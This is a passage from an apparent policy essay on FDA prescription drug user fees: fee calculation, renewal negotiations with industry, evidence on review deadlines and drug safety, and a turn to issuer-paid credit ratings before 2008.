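Program fees are supposed to bring in 80 percent of the fee revenue and application fees the other 20 percent. The number of applications varies a lot from year to year, while the number of drugs on the market hardly changes. In fiscal year 2024, application fees brought in 25 percent less than the FDA had planned, but program fees brought in 6 percent more, so the total fell short by only about 0.1 percent.

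Many applicants pay nothing. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee, and small companies can get a waiver for their first application. Fewer than half of the applications in 2024 carried a fee, counting two half-fee applications as one. Since the FDA has to raise the same total, the exemptions increase the fee for everyone else. Kish showed that the fee would be about half as high without them.

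### One year's calculation

The FDA sets prescription drug fees by first working out how much money it should raise in total, then dividing that sum among the payers (*Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025).

It starts with a base amount carried over from the previous year and adjusts it for inflation. The FDA's cost per employee had been rising by 5.4494 percent a year, and staff made up 62.9725 percent of the program's costs. Consumer prices around Washington had been rising by 4.3202 percent a year, and the FDA applies that rate to the remaining 37.0275 percent. The inflation adjustment is the weighted average of the two:

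5.4494% × 0.629725 + 4.3202% × 0.370275 = 5.0313%

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base amount | $1,434,377,467 |
| Inflation, at 5.0313 percent | $72,167,833 |
| Hiring and keeping specialist staff | $4,000,000 |
| Extra workload | $0 |
| New posts under the 2022 agreement | $4,864,860 |
| Topping up the reserve | $0 |
| Other costs of the 2022 agreement | $40,627,674 |
| **Total, rounded to the nearest thousand** | **$1,556,038,000** |

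Two of the adjustments did not change the fees that year. The FDA forecast how many applications, meetings and drug trials it would handle, and concluded that the money it already expected would cover any extra staff. The law also requires it to hold a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks of spending. It expected to have 10.28 weeks' worth, so it did not need to adjust the fees.

Application fees had to supply 20 percent of the total, or $311,207,600. Over the previous ten years, the FDA had received the equivalent of 66.469 full-fee applications a year on average. Dividing $311,207,600 by that average gives a fee of $4,682,003. Program fees had to supply the other $1,244,830,400. The FDA expected 2,815 program fees, so each came to $442,213.

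Because the FDA sets its total fee revenue before it calculates each fee, it gains almost no income by approving more drugs. Only approved drugs owe the program fee, which makes it resemble the patent office's renewal fees. But if the FDA had expected one more fee-paying drug in 2026, the program fee would have fallen by about $157 per drug and the planned total would have stayed the same. If the FDA forces a drug off the market, the owners of other drugs make up the lost fee the following year. An approval or refusal affects the FDA's income only slightly and briefly, when the number of payers differs from the forecast.

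The workload adjustment can raise the FDA's total fee revenue when companies run more trials and submit more applications. This gives the FDA a mild financial interest in a busy drug industry, though the extra money comes with extra work.

### The floor under public money

Congress meant the fees to add to the FDA's taxpayer funding rather than replace it. The law therefore lets the FDA collect and spend the fees only if taxpayer funding stays above a floor, often called the "trigger".

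The floor on public funding has two parts, both based on 1997 levels and adjusted for inflation. In 2025, Congress had to give the FDA at least $1.59 billion for salaries and expenses, and the FDA had to spend at least $288 million of public money on drug review. The actual figures were well above these minimums, at $3.52 billion and $399 million.

The trigger does little to protect public funding at these levels. In 2025, Congress could have cut the FDA's public funding by more than half without breaching the first part, and public money for drug review by about 28 percent without breaching the second. The floor rises only with inflation, while the program has grown much faster, so the industry's share could climb from 7 to 77 percent without setting off the trigger. If Congress went below the floor, the FDA would lose the industry's fees on top of the public money Congress had cut.

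A third condition is that Congress's annual spending law must state how much the FDA may collect in fees. The FDA still holds $78.9 million in fees from before 2010 that it cannot spend, because the money exceeded the amounts Congress had approved in those years. Congress has since changed the wording so that the FDA can spend any later surplus.

### What the companies get in return

Companies get a timetable in exchange for the fees. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to finish 90 percent of standard reviews within 12 months of submission. For priority drugs, which could be a significant improvement on existing treatments, it aims for eight months. The current agreement has 42 such goals. Some cover changes in manufacturing, and another is to respond within 30 days, in 90 percent of cases, when a company asks the FDA to lift a halt on a clinical trial.

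A refusal on time meets the FDA's deadline just as an approval does, so the deadlines do not reward the agency for approving drugs. Critics still worry that reviewers in a hurry might miss dangers.

From 2018 to 2024 the FDA met most of its review goals. It did worse at scheduling meetings with companies, which now request more than 4,500 a year. In 2024 it scheduled 76 to 86 percent of meetings of each main type on time, against a goal of 90 percent.

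### Bargaining over renewal

At each five-year renewal of PDUFA, the FDA writes a new commitment letter listing what it will do with the money. The current version, the seventh, expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA and industry have already negotiated the eighth, PDUFA VIII, which would last until 2032.

By law, the FDA first holds a public meeting and takes written comments. It then negotiates with the industry's trade associations in closed sessions and must publish minutes within 30 days of each one. During the talks, it must also meet patient and consumer groups at least once a month. Afterwards it publishes the proposed letter, takes comments again, and sends Congress a final version.

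For PDUFA VIII, the public meeting was in July 2025 and talks with industry began that November. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry up to January 8, 2026, and three with patient and consumer groups up to January 9. These counts exaggerate the gap somewhat, because most of the industry sessions were small working groups on subjects such as finance or manufacturing. But industry's representatives also had a different role from the other groups, because they proposed and revised the text of the letter. According to FDA minutes from February 2026, industry proposed changes to the agency's draft wording on how it would review plans for the most important trials, and the agency agreed to respond at a later meeting.

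Patient and consumer groups mostly received updates on the negotiations. In April 2026 they got an overview of the proposed agreement and raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to minutes from the FDA (2026). Their seventh meeting, in May, lasted half an hour, and its stated purpose was to confirm that the talks with industry had ended.

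The FDA released the letter in August 2026 and must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027. Congress does not have to accept them, and it makes the final decision on the wording (Holland & Knight, 2026). But in practice it receives a nearly finished bill. The package for the previous renewal included proposed statutory language and a marked-up copy of the existing law, along with the performance goals (Congressional Record, 2022).

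Congress also has little time to consider each renewal and a strong reason to approve it. If the law lapses, the FDA can't collect the fees that pay for three quarters of drug review. At the end of fiscal year 2025, its fee reserves would have lasted about 11.5 weeks. The president signed the last renewal on September 30, 2022, the day the previous one ran out. A member of Congress who tried to block it over one of the commitments would have put reviewers' salaries at risk.

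### What industry asked for and got

The two main trade associations set out their aims at the July 2025 meeting. PhRMA wanted the FDA to help more drugs win approval in the first round of review, so that fewer companies would have to fix problems and resubmit. It also wanted the FDA to make earlier pilot programs part of its normal work. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), which has about 1,000 members, many of them small companies, asked for predictable fees, better communication and more accountability for missed targets.

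The proposed letter gives them much of this. BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026) reports that the FDA would keep its existing review timelines and pay outsiders to study what determines the outcome of first-round reviews. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a law firm's guide for drug companies, describes a new program for handling problems at drug factories that can lead the FDA to refuse an application. A company could discuss its factories with the FDA a few months before applying. After an inspection, the FDA would tell the company which findings might lead to a refusal, and they could meet to discuss the company's repairs. The FDA could then extend its deadline once, by three months, to allow approval in the first round.

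The FDA got some of what it wanted too. Companies that request certain kinds of face-to-face meeting would have to explain why a written answer wouldn't be enough. The FDA also proposed changes to the fees, which Congress would have to enact. A company would pay half the usual application fee if it had run at least one early-stage trial in the United States. Only American companies would qualify for the small-business waiver. A company with a drug for a rare disease would pay half the application fee when it first sought approval to sell the drug for a common disease.

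The terms moved towards what the companies had asked for, but most of their gains were in speed and communication, which the FDA also wants to improve. For example, a company that repairs its factory before the FDA decides on its drug can get the drug to patients sooner without the FDA lowering its standard. The letter is good evidence that the industry helps decide how the FDA spends its time, but weak evidence that it can buy a favorable decision.

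Consumer groups had different priorities. At the 2025 meeting, Amanda Berhaupt of the National Center for Health Research, a think tank that takes no money from medical product companies, asked for goals on monitoring drugs after approval, covering the follow-up studies that confirm whether a drug approved on early evidence works. Patricia Kelmar of the consumer group PIRG wanted the FDA to deny faster approval to companies that had failed to complete such studies for earlier drugs. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, the safety section of the letter keeps a 90-day goal for reviewing how companies plan to assess their safety programs and continues support for Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drugs on the market. Neither Berhaupt's nor Kelmar's proposal appears in the summary.

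### Does the letter contain policy?

The FDA says it does not negotiate policy with the industry. Its slides for the 2025 meeting include "No discussion of policy", and Kish called the result "a process agreement". BIO's representative added that the program cannot change the FDA's legal requirements, that its goals never concern a particular application, and that the fees are never tied to the outcome of a review.

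This is true in the narrow sense that only Congress can change the legal standard for approving a drug. But the seventh letter contained more than 250 commitments besides the review goals, including over 30 new or revised guidance documents and over 70 new or updated programs and processes. The FDA uses guidance to tell companies what evidence it expects, so deciding which guidance to write first is a policy choice in the ordinary sense.

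The FDA's growing use of "real-world evidence", which is data from outside the usual controlled trials, shows how changes in procedure can become changes in policy. Under the sixth fee agreement, which began in 2018, the FDA explored using such evidence in its decisions. Under the seventh, it ran a pilot program to improve the evidence's quality and acceptability. Under the eighth, it would handle such evidence through its ordinary reviews and meetings. None of the agreements changed the legal standard of proof, and reviewers can still reject poor data, but over the three agreements an unusual kind of evidence became routine. The FDA has also promised to keep reporting on its use each year, which would help outsiders judge whether the agency's standards are slipping.

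The bill that renews the fees can also include policy changes that the letter leaves out. Irene Ulrich of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, another consumer group, gave the 1997 renewal as an example. That act also allowed the FDA to approve some drugs based on one well-controlled study, when the accepted practice had been to require two.

The ban on discussing policy may limit the public more than the industry. The FDA told members of the public to keep their comments to process and funding, which excluded anyone who mainly wanted stricter standards of evidence. But Makary told the same audience that he was touring the country to hear from drug company chief executives, and that some of their suggestions were about policy and regulation.

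### Who should take part in the talks

Most of the consumer advocates accept that the FDA needs the fees. Berhaupt, who used to work at the agency, said public funding was not enough and the fees paid for expertise and gave reviewers adequate time. But she objected to how the FDA decides what to do with the money. She wanted patients and health professionals at least to be allowed to watch the negotiations live, because past minutes had been too vague for outsiders to respond to. She also wanted patient advocates and researchers without ties to industry to be represented in the talks.

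Kelmar asked for smaller changes that might matter just as much. The FDA should publish plain-language summaries of its talks with industry, with enough context to show what is at stake, before it meets consumer groups. It should also find ways to hear from patients and caregivers who can't attend meetings during the working day. Public Citizen's *Comments to the FDA about the Eighth Reauthorization* also put a change to the process ahead of its other suggestions.

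Defenders of the present system point first to its results. BIO says the average review now often takes less than ten months, compared with more than two years before PDUFA. PhRMA says close to 70 percent of the new medicines approved in 2024 reached American patients first. The fees may not explain all of the improvement, since the FDA was already hiring reviewers before they began, but the agency would find it hard to maintain its current pace without replacing the about $1.4 billion a year that industry pays.

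Negotiating with the companies also has practical advantages. They know where applications get stuck, and they are more likely to accept higher fees if they can see what the money will buy. Because trade associations negotiate for the whole industry, no company can use the talks to bargain over its own drug. Much of the work is highly technical, and few patient groups could send qualified people to dozens of sessions on reserve funds and factory inspections.

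These are good reasons to include companies in the negotiations, but not to bar observers. Observers would cost the FDA little, and they could notice when a discussion of process had become one about standards of evidence without mastering every technical detail. Including consumer groups as participants would be harder, because someone would have to choose the groups and pay for their experts. If the money came from the fees, companies would be paying for the consumer groups' experts as well as their own.

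## Whether fees made the FDA more lenient

A drug regulator becomes more lenient when it approves drugs that it would once have refused on the same evidence. Researchers cannot observe this directly, because they don't know how the FDA would have judged the same drugs if taxpayers had paid all its reviewers. They have instead measured how fast the FDA decides, when it decides, and how many approved drugs later turn out to be dangerous.

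### Faster approvals

GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) reports that the FDA's median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Over the same years, the staff assigned to review drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) grew from about 1,300 to about 2,300.

Approvals were already getting faster before the fees. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) used FDA data on 662 drugs to estimate what would have happened without PDUFA, adjusting for the type of drug and the disease it treated. Approval times had been falling by about 1.7 percent a year, and at that rate they would have gone from 24.2 months in the early 1990s to 20.4 months in 2002. They fell to 14.2 months instead, so PDUFA accounts for roughly six months of the ten-month drop. Most of its effect came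 in the first five years. One of the economists, Tomas Philipson, was advising the FDA's commissioner at the time.

This estimate covers the combined effect of PDUFA's money, staff and deadlines. In a 2003 study, Carpenter and colleagues tried to separate these effects and found that the number of staff mattered much more than who paid them. They estimated that if staffing had stayed at its 1980 level, the average approval would still have taken about 24 months in the 1990s. They also looked for effects of PDUFA beyond the extra staff, but Outsourcing-Pharma quotes Carpenter calling those analyses "unrevealing". The two studies are compatible if PDUFA worked mainly by paying for reviewers. In that case, Congress could have achieved much the same speed by paying for them with taxpayers' money.

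The FDA often met its review deadlines without approving the drug. In PDUFA's first five years, it aimed to answer 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months, and it generally met its targets. But only 14 percent of the standard drugs in Berndt and colleagues' sample from those years won approval that quickly, even though the sample contained only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. Many of the others presumably got a list of problems to fix first. If reviewers had felt obliged to approve drugs by the deadline, far more would have won approval in the first year.

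More money did not always bring faster approvals. GAO found that the median approval time for standard drugs with a new active ingredient rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 months in 2001, while annual spending from fees rose from $102 million to $161 million.

### Approvals just before the deadline

The deadlines that came with the fees may have changed decisions more than the fees themselves did. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the finding. Carpenter studied the question again with different co-authors and data covering a longer period.

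Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. They expected approvals to bunch up just before the review deadline, because a review that missed it no longer counted towards the FDA's yearly target, so the agency had less reason to hurry. The FDA also had reason to fear losing fee money if it missed too many deadlines.

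Approvals did bunch up around the deadlines. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the estimated rate of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before PDUFA. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months. After 1997, when the deadline became ten months, the peak moved to the tenth month. It is hard to think of a reason for this shift other than the deadline.

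A further analysis tracked 337 drugs that companies submitted between 1993 and 2006. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those that the FDA approved in the last two months before their deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a new boxed warning, the most serious kind of warning on a drug's label, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. They also had more safety alerts.

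These estimates are very imprecise. The standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Withdrawals are so rare that a mistake about one or two drugs could change the result substantially.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the FDA ran out of time for the last stages of a review, when it settles the wording of the label and consults outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had to rush labels at the end of reviews. The FDA was also less likely to send a drug to an advisory committee after review deadlines were introduced. There was weaker evidence that committees saw a smaller share of the drugs approved just before a deadline.

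If this explanation is right, the harm came more from haste than from leniency. With another month, a reviewer might have approved the same drug with a stronger warning on its label. The study can't show whether deadlines caused the FDA to approve drugs it would otherwise have refused, because it includes only approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues left out the others partly because the FDA does not consistently release data on them. They also point out that a hurried reviewer with serious doubts could refuse the drug and send the work back to the company, which would put the FDA's reputation at much less risk than a bad approval.

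Three FDA researchers, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, challenged the link between deadlines and safety problems in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the 2012 study contained several clear data errors and left out obvious factors that could affect both a drug's approval date and its safety. After they corrected the errors and added those factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. They work for the agency whose decisions were in question, but the small number of withdrawals makes their objection plausible. Carpenter and colleagues had matched drugs with similar characteristics to make the comparison fairer and still found a link, though they acknowledged that an unmeasured difference between the drugs could explain it.

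There is strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, but the evidence that they made drugs less safe is contested. Either way, a legislature could charge AI developers fees without promising them a decision by a certain date.

### Harm to patients

Grabowski and Wang explain in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* why PDUFA could have made drugs either safer or more dangerous. With the same staff, a shorter review leaves less time to find problems. But the fees paid for more staff, who could find more problems in the same time. We need data to determine which effect was larger.

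The simplest test is to count how many approved drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons. GAO found that the FDA approved 193 drugs with new active ingredients from 1985 to 1992, of which six were later withdrawn (3.1 percent). From 1993 to 2000 it approved 259, of which nine were later withdrawn (3.5 percent). GAO called this an increase, but the FDA disputed that the increase was real. The FDA had the better argument, because one fewer withdrawal in the second period would have made the two rates almost identical.

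Withdrawal rates for shorter periods differ more but are less reliable. The rate was 4.4 percent for drugs approved from 1985 to 1988, 2.0 percent for the next four years, 1.6 percent for the first four years of PDUFA, and 5.3 percent for the four years after that. Critics can cite the last figure, but the rate was lowest just after the fees began, which suggests that industry money by itself did not make the FDA careless. Deadlines got shorter in the later period, but the numbers are too small to show whether this raised the withdrawal rate.

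Withdrawals are also an imperfect measure of the FDA's mistakes. The diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on the market despite deaths from liver failure until safer alternatives became available. The antibiotic Raxar was withdrawn after relatively few reports of harm because doctors already had other choices. Some drugs were withdrawn because doctors and patients used them in ways the label warned against.

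Boxed warnings are more common than withdrawals, so they give researchers more cases to count. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) counted both. After up to 16 years on the market, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after PDUFA had received a new boxed warning or been withdrawn, compared with 21.2 for drugs approved before it. According to The Hospitalist, of the 748 drugs in the sample, 114 received boxed warnings and 32 were withdrawn.

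This is better evidence of a change than GAO's count, but it doesn't identify the cause. NCPA, a free-market think tank, objected that a withdrawal and a boxed warning mean different things, because a drug with a warning is still useful enough to sell. The FDA may also have become quicker to add warnings. Half of the boxed warnings came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years, so the warnings on many of the newer drugs reflect the FDA's habits in the 2000s. The study concluded that it could not establish causality. Wolfe (2014), a co-author of the study and longtime critic of the industry, thought the causes probably included the changes in law, regulation and attitudes that came with each renewal of PDUFA, as well as the money.

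Other researchers have tried to link harm to the length of each drug's review. *The risk we bear* (Olson 2008) studied drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, adjusting for how widely patients used each drug, how novel it was, and whether other countries had it first. AHRQ, the federal health research agency that helped pay for the study, reports the results in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. Doctors and patients reported 96,751 serious reactions to the 310 drugs within two years of approval, an average of about 312 per drug. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12 percent more serious reactions and 11 percent more deaths.

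Grabowski and Wang found no such link. They counted reports of serious reactions to 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002. The number of reports varied with how novel the drug was and how long patients abroad had already been taking it. A drug sold in another country for 12 months before its American launch had about 20 fewer reports a year than one launched first in the United States, compared with an average of 60 for all drugs.

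Foreign sales matter because clinical trials involve at most a few thousand patients and usually miss side effects that affect fewer than one patient in a thousand. Before the mid-1990s, most new drugs reached Europe before the United States, so the FDA could learn from what happened to European patients. Faster approvals meant that American patients were more often the first to experience rare side effects. This harm comes from speed and would occur even if every reviewer applied the same standard as before.

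The two studies used different samples and measured drug use differently, which may explain why they disagree. About 31 percent of Olson's drugs entered review before PDUFA, compared with 18 percent of the yearly observations in Grabowski and Wang's data, so Olson had more slow reviews to compare against. Olson estimated how many people took each drug from a national survey of medical spending, while Grabowski and Wang used sales to pharmacies and hospitals. An error in these estimates can make a widely used drug look dangerous. Both studies relied on voluntary reports of adverse reactions, which miss many cases and do not prove that the drug caused the reactions reported.

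The studies agree more closely about the fees. Olson found little association between the fee program and serious reactions after accounting for the speed of review. Grabowski and Wang found no significant difference in safety between drugs submitted under PDUFA and earlier ones, whether or not they accounted for review time. If the fees did make drugs less safe, they probably did so by speeding up reviews.

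The FDA can approve a drug quickly without rushing the review. Flatland's *One-Third Of New Drugs Had Safety Problems After FDA Approval* (2017) reports that Yale researchers found that 71 of the 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later left the market, got a boxed warning or prompted a safety announcement. But KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety* reports that drugs approved in under 200 days were less likely to have these problems. The researchers guessed that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety, so reviewers can approve them quickly. Comparing fast and slow approvals therefore partly compares easy and difficult cases.

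### Lives saved by earlier approval

A regulator can also do harm by being too strict. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims and their families may complain to Congress, but if it delays a good drug, people may die without anyone knowing the drug would have saved them. Berndt and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that this makes FDA staff worry too much about bad approvals and too little about delays. If so, some extra leniency would serve the public, and by Carpenter and Moss's definition it would not be capture.

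In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues estimate that earlier access to drugs under PDUFA was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They later lowered the bottom of this range to 140,000. They put the years lost to unsafe drugs at no more than about 56,000. On these figures, PDUFA did far more good than harm.

Philipson and colleagues calculated the larger number from the economic gain of selling drugs earlier, not from a count of patients who lived longer. They estimated the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and converted it into years of life, at an implied rate of $100,000 per year. But $11 billion to $13 billion of the gain went to drug companies as profit. Consumers gained between $5 billion and $19 billion, depending on how much companies could charge while they held patents. At the same rate, consumers' share comes to between 50,000 and 190,000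 years of life. The low end of that range is close to the upper estimate of the harm.

The estimate of harm attributes to PDUFA all the harm from withdrawn drugs that companies submitted after the program began, though some would have been approved anyway. It also assumes that none of these drugs helped anyone. Both assumptions bias the estimate upward. But because it covers only withdrawn drugs, it leaves out the harm from dangerous drugs that stayed on sale and the cost of drugs that didn't work, which biases it downward.

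The benefits probably outweigh the harm, since the estimate's assumptions about withdrawals favor the critics, and getting drugs for serious diseases about six months sooner can help patients a great deal. This is a good argument for giving a regulator enough staff, but a weaker one for taking the money from industry, because taxpayer-funded reviewers would have helped patients just as much.

### Standards of evidence

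Reports of side effects reveal little about whether the FDA now accepts weaker proof that drugs work. A useless drug may be quite safe.

A rise in the share of applications that succeed would be one sign of falling standards. The FDA approved about 60 percent of the drugs it reviewed in the early 1990s and 80 percent by 2000, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians. But companies may also have sent in better applications. Grabowski and Wang note that the average number of patients in trials of successful drugs grew considerably after the early 1990s. Companies are also more likely to supply the evidence the FDA wants if they know what it is, and the 1997 renewal set goals for FDA meetings with companies during drug development. By 2001 the agency was receiving 1,471 requests for meetings a year.

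In 1998 the consumer group Public Citizen surveyed the doctors who reviewed new drugs for the FDA. *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* (Lurie, 2002), a statement for the same group, reports that these reviewers had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years. Public Citizen wanted an official investigation into whether standards had fallen. The survey shows that managers overruled reviewers fairly often, but without a similar survey from before 1992, it can't show that the fees made this more common.

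Faster routes to approval have become normal. In 2024, *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that over half of the products approved since 1980 had used at least one special designation or expedited route. Since PDUFA began, more than one in ten new approvals have relied on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement, such as tumor size, that stands in for a benefit, such as longer life. Since 2012, more than one in five have had "breakthrough" status, which companies can get with preliminary evidence from patients.

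These routes do let companies start selling a drug with less proof, but both companies and AIDS activists pushed for them. Under pressure from the activists, the FDA created an expedited process for life-threatening diseases in 1988, four years before the fees. It introduced "accelerated approval", which allows surrogate endpoints, in 1992. PDUFA began the same year, so comparing approvals before and after 1992 can't separate the effects of the two.

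### The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab

In 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. Doctors for America, a physicians' advocacy group, pointed out that the FDA had relied on an unvalidated surrogate endpoint. The endpoint was a reduction in amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Less amyloid does not necessarily mean better memory. Several experts, including members of the FDA's independent advisory committee, had also raised concerns about significant safety risks.

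The decision looks like what critics of the fees would predict. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* argues that successive fee agreements have made the FDA's relationship with industry more cooperative. An official who spends years helping a company plan its trials may come to want the drug to succeed and then read doubtful results too generously.

But the fees gave the FDA almost no direct financial reason to approve this particular drug, because the FDA sets its total fee revenue in advance. Other explanations for the approval would apply just as well to an agency funded entirely by taxes. Patients with Alzheimer's had few treatments, and their families wanted more. The law allowed the FDA to accept a surrogate endpoint that was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and an official could sincerely believe that amyloid met that test. The FDA was also free to reject its advisers'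 recommendations.

To show that the fees were responsible, one would need to know what the same officials would have decided about the same trials if someone else had paid. No investigation of a single drug can establish that. Emails might show that officials were too close to a company, but a taxpayer-funded agency would also have to talk to companies about their trials, so the emails would not show that the fees caused the closeness. A better approach would be to check, across many decisions, whether the FDA overrules its advisers more often when it has more to gain from the applicant.

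### Which channels have support

Of the five ways funding could influence a regulator, bargaining over renewal is the best supported by evidence. The 1997 renewal moved the deadline for standard drugs, and the peak in approvals moved with it. The agreements also affected which dangers the FDA had the money to look for. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend fees on many of the activities that monitor drugs after approval. A National Academies report found that the growth in the FDA's drug center had gone largely into shortening reviews and related work, such as meetings with industry, rather than into strengthening everything the center does. GAO found that reviewers were skipping training to meet deadlines, and that other FDA programs, such as food safety and medical devices, were getting a smaller share of the agency's money.

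The bargain can also change in the public's favor. In the 2002 renewal, the industry's trade associations agreed to let the FDA spend about $71 million in fees over five years on managing drug risks, enough for 100 new staff. But the FDA couldn't use fees for this work until the renewal.

There is some evidence that the FDA did not favor large payers. Big drug companies get faster approvals, and *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested whether capture could explain this, using 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. It found that the main reasons were the FDA's familiarity with these companies from earlier applications and its preference for the first drugs for a disease. The 2012 study of deadlines also checked whether drugs from experienced companies had more safety problems, and found only a weak association with boxed warnings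 and none with withdrawals. Neither study measured how much each company paid in fees, and a faster approval is not necessarily a more lenient one.

Researchers have not properly tested whether the FDA favors applications that bring in money. Frakes and Wasserman tested this at the patent office by comparing types of application that brought in different fees. A similar comparison might work at the FDA, which charges no application fee for rare-disease drugs or a small company's first application. Grabowski and Wang found that rare-disease drugs did not have more serious reactions than others, but this is little evidence of whether the FDA demanded equal proof that they worked. Comparing rare-disease drugs with others would be difficult because the FDA may rightly accept smaller trials for a disease that few people have. Small companies' first and second applications might be easier to compare,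 since only the first is free.

None of these studies tests whether threats from Congress to cut the FDA's budget affect its decisions. They also cannot show what happens when the payer can take its business elsewhere, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States can apply only to the FDA.

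## Issuer-paid credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that disliked one agency's credit rating could ask another agency for a better one, and it paid whichever agency it chose. A drug company dealing with the FDA had no such choice. Ratings are also easier to check than drug approvals, because borrowers eventually either repay or default. If many debts with an agency's safest grade default, the agency was either too generous or very unlucky.

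### What a rating is

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt on time. The highest grade is AAA, followed by AA, A, BBB and lower grades down to D, which means the borrower has defaulted. Plus and minus signs divide the grades into smaller steps called notches. Debts rated BBB- or higher count as "investment grade", and the rest are "junk".

Darcy points out in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis* that the agencies insist a rating is only an opinion. But investors had reason to treat AAA as practically safe. In Moody's records for 1970 to 2007, the one-year default rate on AAA corporate bonds was about zero. The agencies also said that AAA meant roughly the same thing on a mortgage security as on a corporate bond.

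American regulators relied on these opinions too. Starting in 1975, the SEC's rules used ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies to separate safer securities from riskier ones. According to Langohr (2010), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, an agency could get this status only by showing that the market already trusted its ratings, which was difficult without the status. Moody's, S&P and Fitch had it from the start, and by 2008 they had issued about 99 percent of all outstanding ratings. The rules were not the only cause of this dominance, since Langohr notes that a few agencies already controlled the market before 1975, and also did so in Europe, where the American status didn't apply.

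*Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) gives an example of what a rating could be worth under such rules. For every $100 that an American insurer invested in bonds rated A- or higher, it had to hold 40 cents of its own capital in case of losses. For bonds in the BB range, just below investment grade, it had to hold $4.60. The better grade therefore freed $4.2 million of capital on a $100 million investment. Ratings from private companies thus served partly as government permits, and some investors who relied on ratings had their own reasons to want generous ones.

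### How issuers came to pay

John Moody sold the first ratings to investors in a printed volume in April 1909, when no regulation required anyone to use them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that these ratings changed bond yields, so investors evidently learned something from them. The agencies' reputation suffered when they failed to anticipate the collapse of bond prices that began in late 1929. Their business then stagnated for decades, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of a US Senate inquiry.

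Until 1970, rating agencies charged investors for their publications, which were easy to copy, and did not charge the companies whose bonds they rated. In 1970 the railroad company Penn Central defaulted on $82 million of short-term debt, and nervous investors stopped lending even to sound companies. Those companies became willing to pay for a rating to show they were safe. Moody's began charging issuers that year, and S&P began charging companies for bond ratings in 1974. By 1987 issuers supplied nearly 80 percent of S&P's revenue.

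Langohr argues that issuers will pay for ratings more readily than investors, even without a crisis. An investor who can't find a rating for one bond can buy another, while an issuer has only its own bonds to sell. And once a few investors know a rating, everyone soon does. Charging issuers therefore solved a commercial problem, and anyone who wants investors to pay again has to explain how to stop them from sharing the ratings.

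The change raised ratings. Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds and estimated that the increase lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points. This saved the company that paid for the rating $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

Ratings can rise without becoming less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers another explanation for the rise. Companies may tell an agency more about their private plans and finances once they have a contract with it, and the agency might then raise its grades because it has learned good news. Companies that got more optimistic grades from issuer-paid agencies did go on to earn higher profits. Issuer-paid agencies' default predictions also became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies.

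This seriously challenges the usual reading of the 1970s, but it doesn't easily explain why S&P raised its grades only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain. Perhaps those issuers also shared the most information, but S&P may have both learned more about its clients and favored some of them. For ordinary company bonds in that decade, having issuers pay probably made ratings more generous but no less useful overall.

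### How a bank got a mortgage security rated

Mortgage securities gave issuers much more influence over their ratings than ordinary bonds did. A bank would buy thousands of home loans and sell investors claims on the borrowers' payments, divided into slices called tranches. Losses fell on the bottom tranche first and reached the top one only after wiping out all those below it. Banks then pooled lower tranches from many such deals and divided the new pool in the same way, creating one kind of collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. Other CDOs held bonds or company loans.

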